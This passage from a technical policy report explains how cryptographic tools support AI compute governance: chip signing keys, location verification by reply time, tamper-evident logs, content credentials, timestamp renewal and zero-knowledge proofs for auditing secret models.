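Each of these mechanisms gives someone the authority to sign. Harm can result if the wrong person gets that authority, or if its rightful holder cannot or will not sign.

| Signing key | Normal use | If someone steals it | If its owner loses it or refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate key | Certifies new chips | Imaginary chips can send valid reports | New chips cannot join, but existing ones keep working |
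| Firmware key | Approves the chip's basic software | The thief can approve software that ignores limits, copies data or disables the chip | Known flaws remain unrepaired |
| Licence key | Extends a chip's allowance | Anyone with the thief's help can use their chips without limit | Chips stop when their allowance runs out |
| Rule-approval keys | Change the flexHEG rules | A thief with enough keys can rewrite the rules | The rules freeze, and chips that need regular updates stop |

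A stolen licence key mainly helps people who already have chips, but a stolen firmware key can also give an outsider control over other people's chips. The chip would treat the thief's firmware as genuine, though the thief would still need a way to deliver it, such as access to the owner's network or the update server. If the thief signed and installed firmware with a very high version number, rollback protection could make the chip reject the manufacturer's repair as out of date.

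Promises that a chip has no "kill switch", which would let someone disable it remotely, are less reassuring than they sound, because a company that can sign new firmware may be able to add one later, by choice or under government orders. Nvidia has confirmed that its current location software has no kill switch, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* that China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia over concerns about verification functions.

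One remedy is to require several signatures. The rules of a flexHEG device would change only if enough of the designated parties approved, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. If *n* parties each hold a key and a change needs *k* signatures, an attacker has to steal *k* keys to force a change, while *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block one by refusing to sign. When three of five must sign, an attacker needs three keys, and blocking a change takes three parties. When all five must sign, an attacker needs all five keys, but a single party can block a security repair. If the chips also stop after missing an update, that party could shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

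Requiring more signatures does not help if all the parties use the same algorithm and someone breaks it. The harm could also be permanent. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the rules for accepting future updates, so a single update with forged approval could take away the rightful parties' power to reverse it.

### Checking a chip's location by reply time

Governments that control exports of AI chips want to know where the chips are after the sale, and the regulator in the compute example needs the same information for its count. An owner might falsify the coordinates a chip reports, but the chip's reply time offers a partial check that does not depend on the owner's honesty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the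 chip a signal, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the delay shows how far away it could be.

Suppose the landmark sends an unpredictable number and receives the signed reply after a time *t*. The signal had to travel to the device that signed it and back, and nothing travels faster than light. If *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2.

A round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the landmark that sent the message. The operator cannot make a distant chip look nearer, because passing the message on to it would only delay the reply. Adding delay can, however, make a nearby chip look distant. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle that the chip must lie within, so using several landmarks narrows the area to where all the circles overlap.

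The timing proves only that something able to produce the reply was inside the circle. Only the signature shows that it was a particular chip. If someone has copied the chip's key, a small computer in Malaysia can answer while the chip runs elsewhere, and the measured distance will still be correct for the computer that replied. The landmark also has to be where the verifier thinks it is, with an accurate clock and trustworthy software.

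The measured delay includes the time the chip takes to produce a signature, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the circle's radius. The verifier could subtract that time, but only by assuming that nobody has faster hardware for computing the same signature. The verifier could also account for light travelling through optical fibre at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. This would shrink a 150-kilometre circle to 100 kilometres, but the result would not hold against an operator with a radio link, whose signals travel at almost the full speed of light. Both corrections make the proof depend partly on assumptions about the opponent's equipment, rather than on physics alone.

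Published accuracy figures are different from this bound. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and describes that as enough to identify the country almost every time. But up to half of the measurements can be less accurate than the median, and the figure is no guarantee against an owner who is trying to deceive the system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It can also fail to identify the country near a border. A 1-millisecond reply measured from a landmark in Singapore could come from a chip in Singapore or across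 the strait in Malaysia.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A smuggled chip may also never respond to a location check, and the verifier can't tell from the missing response whether the chip was smuggled, broken or disconnected. CSET concluded that checks based on reply time are more cost-effective than physical inspections, but that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. An inspector at the data centre can check whether the chip is there even if its key has leaked.

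### Chip-location rules in the United States

By early December 2026 the United States was close to legally requiring chips to carry such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. Her anonymous sources said that the text had changed little in negotiations.

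The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require cryptography. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict a periodic inspection can move the evidence beforehand. That version also accepts "company attestations", which are statements by a company rather than signed reports from chips.

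*The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of the same name, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents the law from being read as requiring a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still choose to install one.

Industry has also disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster said it had put nothing in writing. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification”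 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer and co-author of the flexHEG proposals, says that a firmware update would be enough to let chips communicate with landmarks, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service to verify the location and identity of their chips. It gave no starting date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check chips at customers' sites. Both the figure and the description of the service come from Nvidia.

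Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service monitors three generations of chips but supports attestation only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Location data from the older Hopper chips therefore lacks the signed proof of identity that newer chips provide. US authorities broke up a smuggling network that had moved H100s and H200s, both Hopper models, in 2024 and 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) puts the value of those shipments at $160 million or more. Developers have already demonstrated signed location checks on the H100, so the limitation is in the service rather than the chips.

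### How secure today's chips are

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that existing chips are not secure enough to verify a state's compliance on their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says chip-based verification gives the most detailed view of what chips do, but concludes that states could probably circumvent both it and monitoring devices outside the chip until research and infrastructure advance substantially. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, lists protection against tampering by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as trustworthy metering and enforcement in hardware, are the least mature.

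These are expert assessments of mostly unbuilt designs. They are good evidence that no tested solution exists, but much weaker evidence about whether one is possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is optimistic that some version of its own proposal is technically feasible, though it accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security. The outlook is better for less demanding uses. Ansari thinks the H100's existing counters could support domestic regulation in the near term if cloud providers cooperate, even though they are the weakest of the metering designs against a determined cheat.

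Algorithms fixed in silicon raise a different problem, because a chip whose security later fails may be impossible to repair. In the licensing design that Ansari describes, each block checks licences with a dedicated circuit for elliptic-curve signatures, and the factory permanently writes the authority's public key into memory. If someone stole the authority's private key, every chip built this way would accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked. If someone broke the signature scheme, which a large quantum computer could do, the authority could not switch to another, because the circuit can check only one kind.

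Secure boot has the same weakness when the code that checks firmware signatures is permanent. The manufacturer can release firmware with a stronger algorithm, but the chip still uses the old check when it starts. An attacker who can forge the old signature can install other firmware instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that insecure AI chips may need replacing. Some designers therefore prefer hash-based signatures for firmware, since these rely on fewer mathematical assumptions.

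Replacement would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

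### Proposed remedies

How strong an enclosure has to be depends on what the regulator wants from it. For verifying past work, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that nobody could tamper with many chips undetected. To hide the 10,000-chip run in a data centre of 20,000 chips by extracting keys one at a time, a developer would have to open half the enclosures. If inspectors can recognise a broken seal and examine ten enclosures at random, they will miss all the opened ones only about one time in a thousand. Ansari argues for this standard and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect violations rather than make them physically impossible. Seals would not reveal an attack that leaves the enclosure closed, such as a remote break-in or the theft of the manufacturer's key.

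A promise about how chips will be used in future needs more than tamper detection, because a state that no longer cares about being caught could open the enclosures publicly and use the chips as it pleased. To prevent this, the enclosure must disable the chip before the intruder can remove the controls. False alarms then become expensive, because each one disables a working chip. If the detector went off wrongly in one chip in a thousand each year, a data centre with 20,000 chips would lose 20 a year.

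A separate security processor reduces how much of the AI chip the regulator has to trust. In the strongest design that Petrie and Aarne describe, the processor sits directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, so it can check the work without relying on the chip's internal operation. Engineers could build this by modifying the network card that connects the chip to others, possibly without the chip maker's help. This would also make it easier to equip existing machines. However, an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than one built into the same silicon. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance drops when all of a chip's traffic passes through such a processor.

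Rival states would also have to trust the security processor itself. The flexHEG proposals call for open designs that any party can examine for hidden access, and Ansari notes that open-source roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could be a starting point. A factory could still depart from an open design when it makes the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists another research task, scanning a finished chip's layout to check whether it matches the published design.

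## Signed records, logs and content provenance

A signature protects a single report, but it does not stop a developer who holds thousands of reports from deleting the awkward ones. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function to bind all the reports together under one fingerprint. If a report is removed or changed, the log's fingerprint no longer matches the copy that outsiders already hold. The same technique can protect model files, incident records and photographs. Some of this evidence must still be convincing years or decades later, when its keys may have leaked and its algorithms may have failed.

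### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each fingerprint also covers the one before it, as in a chip's record of its start-up software. Changing one entry changes every later fingerprint, so a regulator that kept the latest fingerprint will notice the change. But proofs are long, because the operator must supply the fingerprint of every later entry to show that one entry belongs to the chain. If the 20,000 chips in the compute example each report hourly for thirty days, the log holds 14.4 million reports, and an average proof would contain about 7 million fingerprints.

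A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs. Suppose a log has eight entries with fingerprints *a* to *h*. The operator hashes *a* with *b* to get *ab*, *c* with *d* to get *cd*, and so on. It then hashes *ab* with *cd* to get *abcd*, and *ef* with *gh* to get *efgh*. The root of the tree is H(*abcd*, *efgh*), a single fingerprint that depends on all eight entries.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator hands over the entry and three hashes: *d*, *ab* and *efgh*. The regulator then computes

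1. *c* from the entry itself,
2. *cd* = H(*c*, *d*),
3. *abcd* = H(*ab*, *cd*),
4. root = H(*abcd*, *efgh*),

and compares the result with the root it already holds. To pass off a different entry, the operator would need different data that hashes to the same value at one of these steps. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 14.4 million reports need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

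Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify trees of this kind for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. They put one marker in front of an entry before hashing it and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes. Without the markers, an operator could present the pair of hashes *c*, *d* as a genuine log entry, and the proof would succeed even with a sound hash function.

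The tree also lets an operator prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose the regulator stored the root, *abcd*, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies *efgh*, and the regulator checks that H(*abcd*, *efgh*) equals the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the check would fail. For the log of 14.4 million reports, such a proof needs at most 25 hashes.

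### Why outside witnesses need the root

All these checks require the regulator to already have a root to compare against. If only the operator has the root, it can change any entry, rebuild the tree and present a new root. For 14.4 million reports, this takes about 29 million hash computations, which an ordinary computer can finish in about a minute.

Sending the root to one outsider is not enough either. The operator could keep two trees and show one root to the domestic regulator and another to a foreign inspector, with valid proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues accept that their auditing methods cannot prevent this, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy is to send every new signed root to several independent witnesses, who compare them. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove that the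 operator cheated. Witnesses don't need to see the entries, so a rival state could act as one without learning a developer's training schedule.

Witnesses cannot detect a report that never reached the log. The designers of website certificate logs intended browsers to reject any unlogged certificate, which would give certificate authorities a strong reason to submit everything. A developer has no such reason to submit a report that incriminates it, so the regulator still has to compare the logged chip-hours with the number of chips.

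### Which hash failures threaten old records

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. With a sound 256-bit hash function, finding a collision takes about 2^128 operations, while finding an input that matches an existing fingerprint takes about 2^256. Collisions are therefore likely to become practical first, as they did for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1.

Collisions threaten only new records, whereas a method of matching a given fingerprint threatens old ones too. When someone publishes a collision, a regulator has to stop accepting new records that use the hash function, but because collisions come first, it still has some time to protect the old ones.

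Collisions are most useful to people who write the records. A developer writing an incident report can choose its wording and attachments to produce a collision, but it has far less freedom with a report that a chip generates.

### Model files and incident logs

A developer can sign the fingerprint of a model file so that anyone who downloads the file can check it. A public log would add protection against theft of the signing key. Laurie and colleagues note that their logging method works for any kind of data, so users could refuse any model whose signature is not in a log. A thief would then have to log each forgery, where the developer could see it.

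A developer might submit one model for testing and release another. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the models' fingerprints, unless the developer can produce a collision, in this case a safe model and a dangerous one with the same fingerprint. The evaluator's signed approval would then be valid for both. Model files would suit such an attack because they hold billions of numbers, and small changes to many of them have little effect on behaviour.

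Fingerprints identify only exact copies. Training a model further, or rounding its weights to save memory, changes its fingerprint even if the model behaves almost as before. A regulator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a company is running the file that evaluators tested, but not to show that an unfamiliar file is unrelated to a banned model.

For incident and audit logs, the main danger is that the operator leaves something out. A Merkle tree reveals a deletion only if the entry was in the tree when a witness received the root. If the operator sends roots once a month, it has up to a month to change or delete an entry undetected. Hourly roots reduce that to an hour. The rules can also require an entry every hour, even when nothing has happened, so that a gap is suspicious. An operator could still write "no incidents" during an incident, and the log would preserve the false entry.

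### Content credentials

Under the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard, the provenance label on an image, video or audio file is called a content credential. It includes a hash of the file, so a validator can detect later alterations. According to C2PA (2025), the designers preferred existing technology such as X.509, the certificate format that websites use. The standard therefore also depends on certificate authorities and on a way to revoke certificates.

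*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that checking a credential can show that a protected statement has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the scene was real or that the recorded history is complete. Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot of an AI-generated picture has none, and neither does an old holiday photograph, so a missing credential does not reveal where an image came from. A watermark, a signal hidden in the image, carries less information but can survive copying and be used to find the full record.

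### How Nikon revoked its camera certificates

In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that allowed its Z6 III camera to sign photographs, a service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function would combine a picture from another camera with one of its own and sign the result as authentic. He later got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he could bypass the camera's cryptography without cracking it.

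The failed assumption was that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had recorded. A similar problem arises with AI chips when a developer brings in results computed elsewhere.

Nikon suspended the service, and later that September it told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces the notice, in which Nikon says the credentials on images already signed "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This affected genuine images as well as any forgeries. The flaw had been in the firmware from the first day, so Nikon could not use dates to separate good signatures from bad ones. If a thief had stolen a key on a known date, Nikon could have kept the signatures provably made before then.

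The revocation did not take full effect. Cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service could keep signing and, according to Nikon's manual, still display a revoked certificate as valid. Validators were a bigger problem. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not check for revocation by default, although Horshack's images correctly failed when he forced the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation of his camera's certificate to November 2025. It reports that more than six months later, an Adobe tool still marked the signature on an AI image as valid, while another tool marked it as invalid without showing the revocation.

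Nikon had restored little of the lost trust by the following spring. It had promised to announce when the service would resume, and heise online expected a lasting solution to require new firmware. In May 2026 DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* still described Nikon as working on C2PA functions, although Sony and Leica already supported the standard in some cameras. New firmware could make future signatures credible, but photographers would still need other evidence, such as neighbouring frames or witnesses, to show that an early image was genuine.

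In addition to a signature, Sony's camera authenticity system uses 3D depth detection to verify that the camera photographed a real subject, according to TV Technology's *Key Components of Sony’s Camera Authenticity Solution Now Support Video*. A forger would have to supply convincing depth data as well as an image, but a single firmware flaw might defeat both checks if the same firmware handles them.

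### Weaknesses in the C2PA standard

Golaszewski and colleagues trace the revocation problem to the standard, which makes checking optional out of concern for privacy. It permits only online queries about a certificate and forbids downloadable lists of revoked ones. They argue that lists would protect privacy better, and a list does let users check a certificate without revealing which one.

The researchers also found that validators contradict one another and that some parts of a file are unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, for example, doesn't include location data in what it signs, so they could change a photograph's location without invalidating the signature. C2PA certifies products largely based on what their makers report, without examining source code. In AI oversight, inconsistent validators could cause a dispute even if nobody cheated, because two states might run different approved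 software on the same record and reach opposite conclusions.

In their preprint, the researchers criticize how C2PA combines cryptographic tools that they consider "battle tested" in themselves. Better specifications and software could fix most of these faults. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions, but the researchers say version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

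### Why old signatures lose their force

US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep some financial records for 25. Signed files can stop passing validation sooner. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a C2PA trial by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, so a file can fail without any attack.

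After a certificate expires, a validator cannot determine from the signature alone whether it was created before then. The problem is worse if the private key leaks or someone breaks the algorithm, because forgers can then backdate new signatures.

A trusted timestamp can separate genuine old signatures from backdated ones. The owner of a signed record sends only its fingerprint to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs both. If the record's signature algorithm fails in 2035, a timestamp from 2026 still shows that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it, provided the authority was honest and its own signature has not failed too.

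Many signed photographs lack this protection. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) quotes the software company Camera Bits as saying that most cameras that sign with C2PA lack timestamps. In May, Canon (2026) introduced a system for news organisations that adds trusted timestamps. The capture time in its credentials still comes from the camera's internal clock, and Canon does not guarantee its accuracy. The trusted timestamp therefore gives only the latest date on which the photographer could have taken the picture.

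Timestamps in C2PA have a further weakness because the signed data doesn't refer to them. Golaszewski and colleagues showed by formal analysis, a mathematical examination of the protocol, that an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection. An honest timestamping authority certifies only the present time, so a replacement from it can make a record look newer but not older. If the new date falls after the signing key leaked, a genuine signature looks like a possible forgery, and the record loses its value as evidence.

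### Renewing evidence before a break

A timestamp is a signature and weakens over time in the same way. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), the internet standard RFC 4998, specifies how to renew timestamps for records that must last thirty years or more. It has two procedures, and which one applies depends on what is about to fail.

If the weakness is in the timestamp's signature, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for that hash from an authority that uses a stronger algorithm. It does not need the original records. If the weakness is in the hash function that links the records to the timestamp, the archive has to reread every original record, hash each one together with all the earlier timestamps using a stronger function, and have the result timestamped.

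Suppose a regulator archives a developer's training records in 2026. In 2032, experts begin to doubt the timestamp authority's signature algorithm, so the archive obtains a new timestamp over the old one. In 2040, they begin to doubt the hash function, so the archive rehashes everything with a new one. A court examining the records in 2056 would check that each timestamp was still sound when the next one covered it, and that the last is still sound. If they were, the court could rely on the 2026 date even if every algorithm from that year had since failed.

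One timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree covers millions of records, so an archive needs few timestamps. Gondrom and colleagues add that the archive can delete one record without weakening the proof for the others. Software for both procedures exists, including in the widely used Bouncy Castle library.

Computing the new hashes is easy. Reading 100 terabytes of training data at one gigabyte per second takes about 28 hours. The harder problem in AI oversight is that the regulator may not have the data. A developer who wants to protect its secrets will prefer to hand over only hashes, and nobody can compute a new hash from an old one. The developer would have to compute the new hash from the data, and the regulator couldn't immediately tell whether it covered the same data as the old one. The regulator could keep both hashes and require any file the developer later produces to match both.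 This would expose a false renewal when the developer opened the record, but by then the regulator might have lost its chance to renew properly.

If a timestamp covers an encrypted file, the archive cannot switch to a stronger cipher without breaking the link between the file and its timestamp. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping whatever is needed to reproduce the encrypted version exactly, so the owner can store the data in another form and still prove its date.

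### What renewal cannot repair

An archive has to renew a record's timestamp before the cryptography protecting the record is broken. If someone learned to forge signatures in March and the archive obtained a new timestamp in June, the timestamp proves only that the record existed in June, when a forger could already have made it. The archive also cannot renew a fingerprint if the developer has deleted the original data.

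Nobody can be sure of meeting the deadline, because an attacker may keep a break secret. Gondrom and colleagues warn that people may learn only later that an algorithm had already failed when they relied on it. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records for the same data, with different hash functions and with timestamp authorities that use different signature algorithms. The signature algorithms need to differ because many authorities share one, and a break would affect all of them at once, whereas a stolen key affects only one authority.

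Attested AI evidence therefore expires if nobody maintains it, but an archive can postpone the expiry date by renewing the evidence before it expires. The date for maintained evidence depends on the weakest remaining cryptographic tool.

| Evidence | When it stops being convincing | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature without a timestamp | When the certificate expires, or the key or algorithm fails | A trusted timestamp obtained before then |
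| Signature with a trusted timestamp | When the timestamp's own certificate, key or algorithm fails | A new timestamp obtained before then |
| Fingerprint that the regulator received and dated itself | When someone can match a given fingerprint | Hashing the original data again before then |
| Report signed by a device with a hidden flaw | When people learn of the flaw | Nothing, if the flaw was present at the time of signing |

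A fingerprint kept in the regulator's own safe is the most durable of these options for the regulator itself, because it does not depend on any signature. Other people would have to trust the regulator's account of when the fingerprint arrived, so a state that expects to argue its case to others also needs witnesses or timestamps.

A developer with something to hide would benefit if its old records lapsed. An agreement could guard against this by requiring the developer to deposit encrypted copies with a neutral archive at the start, or by treating a missed renewal as a missing report.

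## Zero-knowledge proofs and computation on secret data

A model's fingerprint lets a regulator check that a developer still has the same file, but it doesn't show what the model does. To find that out, the regulator has to run the model or believe the developer's report of running it. A zero-knowledge proof is a third option, in which the developer runs an agreed test on its own machines and proves the score without revealing the weights to the regulator.

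### An audit of a secret model

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that a developer publish its benchmark results with a hash of the weights and a proof that a model with that hash produced them. If the benchmark is public, though, the developer can train on it first. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this by fixing the order of events:

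1. The regulator announces what it will measure, such as how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, and which scores it will accept.
2. The developer turns the model's architecture and the scoring rule into a circuit, a fixed list of additions, multiplications and table lookups on whole numbers.
3. The developer sends a commitment to its weights.
4. Only now does the regulator choose the test questions and send them.
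5. The developer runs the test and returns the score with a proof.
6. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment, the circuit and the questions.

The developer cannot tune the model to the questions because it has already committed to the weights. But it sees the questions, so the regulator needs new ones for the next model.

The proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest developer can always prove a true score. Soundness means that a dishonest developer can almost never prove a false one, and the soundness error is the developer's greatest chance of doing so. Zero knowledge means that the regulator learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers test for this by asking whether someone who lacks the weights, but knows the regulator's random choices in advance, could fabricate everything the regulator sees. If so, the proof cannot contain any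 information about the weights.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the calculation takes about *n*³ multiplications. In a cheaper check devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the regulator picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

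*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, so for *n* = 4,096 it is roughly 1,400 times less work. If *C* contains a wrong entry, it fails the test for at least half of all possible columns. This is because the columns can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position that multiplies the wrong entry. Switching that position from zero to one changes the error in the result, so *C* can pass for at most one column of each pair.

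One round therefore has a soundness error of at most 1/2. With *k* independent rounds, a false claim has to survive all of them, and the chance of that is at most

(1/2)^*k* = 2^−*k*.

After twenty rounds, a wrong *C* has about one chance in a million of passing. The rounds are independent only if the regulator picks a fresh random column each time and the developer has fixed *C* beforehand. A developer who knew the columns in advance could construct a wrong *C* that passes every round. More rounds also don't protect against a faulty circuit or a bug in the regulator's software.

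Modern systems keep the error small without many rounds by drawing random numbers from a much larger set. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, draws from a set of about 2^124 numbers for most of its checks.

Freivalds's check reveals the matrices to the regulator. A zero-knowledge version has to work on numbers that stay sealed, which some commitments allow.

### What a broken commitment gives away

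Liang and colleagues use Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number *m*, the developer picks a random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *g*^*m* · *h*^*r*,

where *g* and *h* are public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the regulator can check additions without opening anything. Multiplications need some extra steps.

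In a small example, exponents wrap around to 0 at 11, and *h* = *g*³. If the developer commits to 2 with *r* = 5, the exponent is 2 + 15 = 17, which wraps around to 6, so *c* = *g*⁶. Committing to 7 with *r* = 7 gives 7 + 21 = 28, which also wraps around to 6. Each of the eleven possible contents has exactly one *r* that produces *g*⁶, so the regulator could not work out from *c* which one the developer chose, even with unlimited computing power. But a developer who knew that *h* = *g*³ could calculate the *r* for any other number and open the commitment as that number instead. In a real system the group is enormous, and finding the exponent that relates *h* to *g* is the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

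No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding (impossible to open in two ways). If only one content fits a commitment, a regulator with unlimited computing power can find it by trying every possibility. Unconditional hiding therefore requires that several contents fit, but then a committer with unlimited computing power could open the commitment in more than one way.

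Pedersen commitments hide data unconditionally, but a future break would let the developer change its claim. If the developer instead publishes the data encrypted under a public key, it cannot change the claim, because the ciphertext has only one correct decryption, but a future break would expose the data. For a test score, unconditional hiding is usually the better choice. A developer who learns to open commitments falsely in 2040 cannot change a result that the regulator checked and dated in 2026, whereas a break of the hiding in 2040 would expose the 2026 weights. For training records that the regulator might not open until 2040, the regulator needs the binding to last, while the developer needs the data to stay secret.

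A short commitment to a whole model cannot be unconditionally binding, because an unconditionally binding commitment has to single out one file among all possible files and so cannot be shorter than the file. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, commits to a model with 400 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, but the commitment is 6.5 megabytes, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A vast number of other files must therefore share that commitment, and the regulator relies on nobody being able to find one.

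### Proofs with and without a trusted setup

The software that South and colleagues used relies on pairings, an operation on elliptic curves. It requires a setup file, which someone creates by choosing a secret number *s* and publishing *g*, *g*^*s*, *g*^(*s*²) and so on. They must then destroy *s*, because anyone who knows it can forge proofs of false statements, and the forgeries look exactly like genuine proofs. The usual safeguard is a ceremony in which many participants each mix in their own secret, so that *s* stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys theirs. Rival states could both take part, and each would then need to trust only itself. The ceremony does not protect against a mathematical break, though, because anyone who learns to compute discrete logarithms can recover *s* from the *g*^*s* in the file.

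Hash-based proofs, such as those of FlashProve and Sable, need no secret setup. The prover writes out the calculation in an error-correcting code, which spreads any false step across much of the encoded record. It commits to the record with a Merkle tree and reveals the entries at a few random positions. Soundness depends on the hash function, and no known quantum attack would seriously weaken a good one.

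| | Pairings | Elliptic curves without a setup secret | Hash functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | South and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | FlashProve, Sable |
| What must hold | Discrete logarithms stay hard and someone destroyed their share of *s* | Discrete logarithms stay hard | Nobody can find collisions |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | False proofs | False proofs | None known that is practical |
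| Proof sizes reported | 13 KB to 1.9 MB, for models of up to about a million parameters | 17 to 20 MiB, for 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 19 MB for 400 billion parameters (FlashProve); 135 MiB for 32 billion (Sable) |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the pairing-based system zkLLM produced a proof of only 183 kilobytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Systems that avoid a secret that could invalidate every proof produce proofs of a few megabytes, although the sizes are not directly comparable because the models and tests differ. For a regulator, the larger proofs are a minor drawback compared with the risk of relying on such a secret.

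Each hash-based proof opens parts of the encoded weights, and the opened parts accumulate over many proofs. Sable does not hide these parts, and Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the opened parts, but the developer has to make a new commitment after 688,127 batches of requests.

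### Replacing the live verifier with a hash function

In the basic audit, the regulator supplies the random choices. The audit may not convince anyone else, because a foreign inspector could suspect that the regulator told the developer those choices in advance. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the need for a live verifier by having the developer compute each "random" choice as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The developer can't pick a convenient value, since changing an earlier message changes the hash. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time.

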